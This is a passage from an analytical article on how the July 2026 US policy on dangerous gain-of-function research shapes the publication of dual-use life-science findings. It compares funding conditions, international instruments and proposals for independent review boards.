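Scientists have firmer duties. If a journal asks them to identify this kind of research in their cover letters, they must describe the precautions they took and say whether their institution had reviewed the work. They must also report any steps their funder required to limit the spread of information. This could help an editor who would otherwise have to guess whether anyone had considered the risks.

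The policy could influence publication more through the plans that scientists write before they receive funding. A researcher whose project might produce a dangerous result must submit a plan to prevent this. The plan may include safeguards such as telling journal publishers about the work before submitting a manuscript, and other ways of managing how information spreads. Once a funding agency approves the project, the researcher must follow the plan as a condition of the grant. A scientist or institution that breaks the policy's terms can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

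Suppose a virologist's plan includes a promise to warn a journal three months before submitting a paper. The promise doesn't bind the journal, which can publish whenever it likes, but the virologist could lose her grant if she breaks it. The government can thus affect the timing of a paper without giving the editor an order. Early warning would also give the editor time to find a suitable security expert, which was difficult in earlier disputes because the manuscript was already finished. Whether editors get this warning will depend on how often reviewers ask for such promises.

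The definition of prohibited research also takes into account the risk of spreading information. Research is dangerous gain-of-function work if it involves one of seven listed outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences", which "could include an information hazard". Information that someone might misuse is therefore not enough by itself to trigger the ban, but it could lead to a ban on an experiment that involves a listed outcome, even if the laboratory is very safe. The policy does not define "information hazard", so two universities could easily reach different conclusions about the same proposal.

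Work done entirely on a computer is much less restricted than laboratory work. Federally funded scientists may still develop biological software and use it to design new organisms, unless the project involves a country, institution or person the government regards as a security concern. The restrictions apply when they plan to make a design in the laboratory and the result would or might meet the definition of dangerous research. This approach fits the view that physical experiments are the main danger better than it fits the argument for controlling data, since a design or a trained model can spread online before any laboratory work begins. The White House science office is to bring agencies together to monitor this area, but this gives them no new power to stop publication.

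Private research is another gap. Institutions that receive any federal life-science funding must look for dangerous work paid for by others and report it each year. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar checks, though not doing so might hurt their chances of funding later. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law.

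### Slow progress by late 2026

One passage of the policy gave agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue detailed guidance, but another gave them 120 days, until 17 November 2026. They also had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to create a single review body for the whole government.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) used the 120-day deadline and allowed suspended projects to go forward for review only once both the guidance and the review body were in place. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes and was telling researchers to watch for agency guidance. Projects that NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous were still on hold. An article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

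The parts of the policy on publication were therefore largely untested, and it was unclear how strict reviewers would be. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter oversight, told the Chinese publication that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice.

The government moved faster on materials. On 5 November, the White House released a policy requiring everyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check their customers and the sequences they order. NIH published instructions for it eight days later, with the first purchasing deadline in July 2027. Such a rule may reduce the danger from a published sequence without restricting the paper, because a reader still has to obtain the DNA to use it.

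### Rules in other countries

No international body can order a journal to withhold a paper. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* compares the main agreements and laws that governments can use, which differ greatly in legal force.

| Instrument | Legal force | Bearing on publication |
|---|---|---|
| WHO framework, 2022 | Voluntary guidance | Advises countries on managing risks throughout a research project |
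| Biological Weapons Convention | Treaty without a way to verify compliance | Bans weapons but does not screen research |
| EU export regulation, 2021 | Binding law that national authorities enforce | Covers exports of controlled items but gives limited oversight of research within institutions |
| US policy, July 2026 | Condition of federal funding | Binds scientists through their grants but only advises journals |

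The World Health Organization's framework is the broadest of these and the easiest for poorer countries to adapt, but nobody can enforce it. The EU regulation is binding in every member state, but it deals with exports and was not designed to weigh the value of a scientific paper.

*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* gives the United States, Denmark and Uganda as examples of countries that have developed their own approaches, which differ greatly in scope and legal authority. It finds formal oversight uneven, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. It recommends that countries introduce safeguards for communicating research among their last steps, more than three years into a programme. The evidence for these safeguards is comparatively weak because the recommendation rests mainly on the author's own synthesis rather than on agreement among established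 guidelines.

These differences limit what any one government can achieve. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2013 that a foreign journal might legally obtain and publish material that American rules kept out of American journals. Rules on scientists are harder to avoid than rules on journals, because it is easier to submit a paper abroad than to move a laboratory there. But a country's rules on scientists still cover only those under its jurisdiction.

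### Who should judge?

Scientists have one well-known success in regulating themselves. In the 1970s, they voluntarily paused some genetic engineering experiments, and at the 1975 Asilomar conference they agreed on precautions that became the starting point for NIH's rules. They also understand the research better than most officials do. For such reasons, the Fink committee in 2004 preferred to leave publication decisions to scientists and journals.

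Evans and colleagues reject this for the most dangerous papers. Judging the risk may require secret intelligence about who wants a weapon, and scientists and editors seldom see that intelligence. Scientists and editors also benefit from publishing, since a paper can make a scientist's career and bring a journal readers. Donald Kennedy of *Science* said of the 1918 flu paper that he would "have published the paper even if the NSABB had voted otherwise". Evans and colleagues are troubled that an editor was prepared to overrule an expert body on a question of public safety. They conclude that some government censorship is justified when a catastrophe is a real possibility.

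They are almost as worried about the censors. An official who blocks a useful paper is unlikely to be blamed for a vaccine that nobody develops, but one who approves a paper that a terrorist later uses may lose their job. Officials therefore have reason to exaggerate the harm and play down the benefit. Scientists who cannot predict these decisions may also avoid harmless projects. Telling officials to give extra weight to scientific freedom would not help much, because scientists would still have to guess how a particular official would weigh it against the risk.

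Their remedy draws on free speech law. The people who judge research should be independent of politicians facing election and of any agency with a stake in the decision. Suppressing information should also require a stronger justification than refusing to fund an experiment. This seems sensible, since a scientist who loses a grant can look for another funder, but one who is legally banned from publishing has no lawful alternative.

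The NSABB does not meet their standard of independence. It can have up to 25 voting members and takes up questions at the government's request, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. NIH coordinates the board, can influence who sits on it, and pays for much of the research it discusses. In 2014, NIH dismissed the remaining original members as concern about gain-of-function research grew. Evans and colleagues say the dismissals caused controversy.

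The review body in the July 2026 policy would be more independent in some ways. It would serve all agencies, its members would have to confirm they had no conflicts of interest, and it would publish a yearly report on its recommendations. But the funding agencies would set it up, officials could sit on it, and the president's office must approve every agency's plan for carrying out the policy. The body could therefore resist pressure from a single agency such as NIH more easily than pressure from the White House. It would make recommendations on funding, not on whether a journal should print a finished paper.

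Others want a board with a firmer legal basis. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an independent US authority. According to the GAO, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills in March 2025 for an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk life-science research. One version, the *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. Senator Rand Paul reported it from committee that September. A separate Senate bill would deny federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function experiments.

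An independent board created by law would be harder for a president to reshape than one created by a policy. But because these bills deal with funding, such a board would have no obvious authority over a privately funded discovery. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service listed stronger options for Congress, including compulsory federal review before scientists publish any potential research of concern, and licences to do such experiments and see the results. It warned that these options might reduce the number and quality of studies. Compulsory review would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge, and it would end the export exemption for the papers it covered.

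An international body could in theory deal with scientists who look for a more permissive country. Governments would have to give up some control over research and security, which no existing agreement requires them to do for publication. The body's membership would also matter a great deal. The NSABB, which included security specialists, and the World Health Organization's group of mostly public health and influenza experts at first disagreed about redacting the H5N1 papers. The groups had different information and met at different times, so their membership may not explain the whole disagreement. But a country that chose who should judge such papers would also influence how often the judges favored publication.
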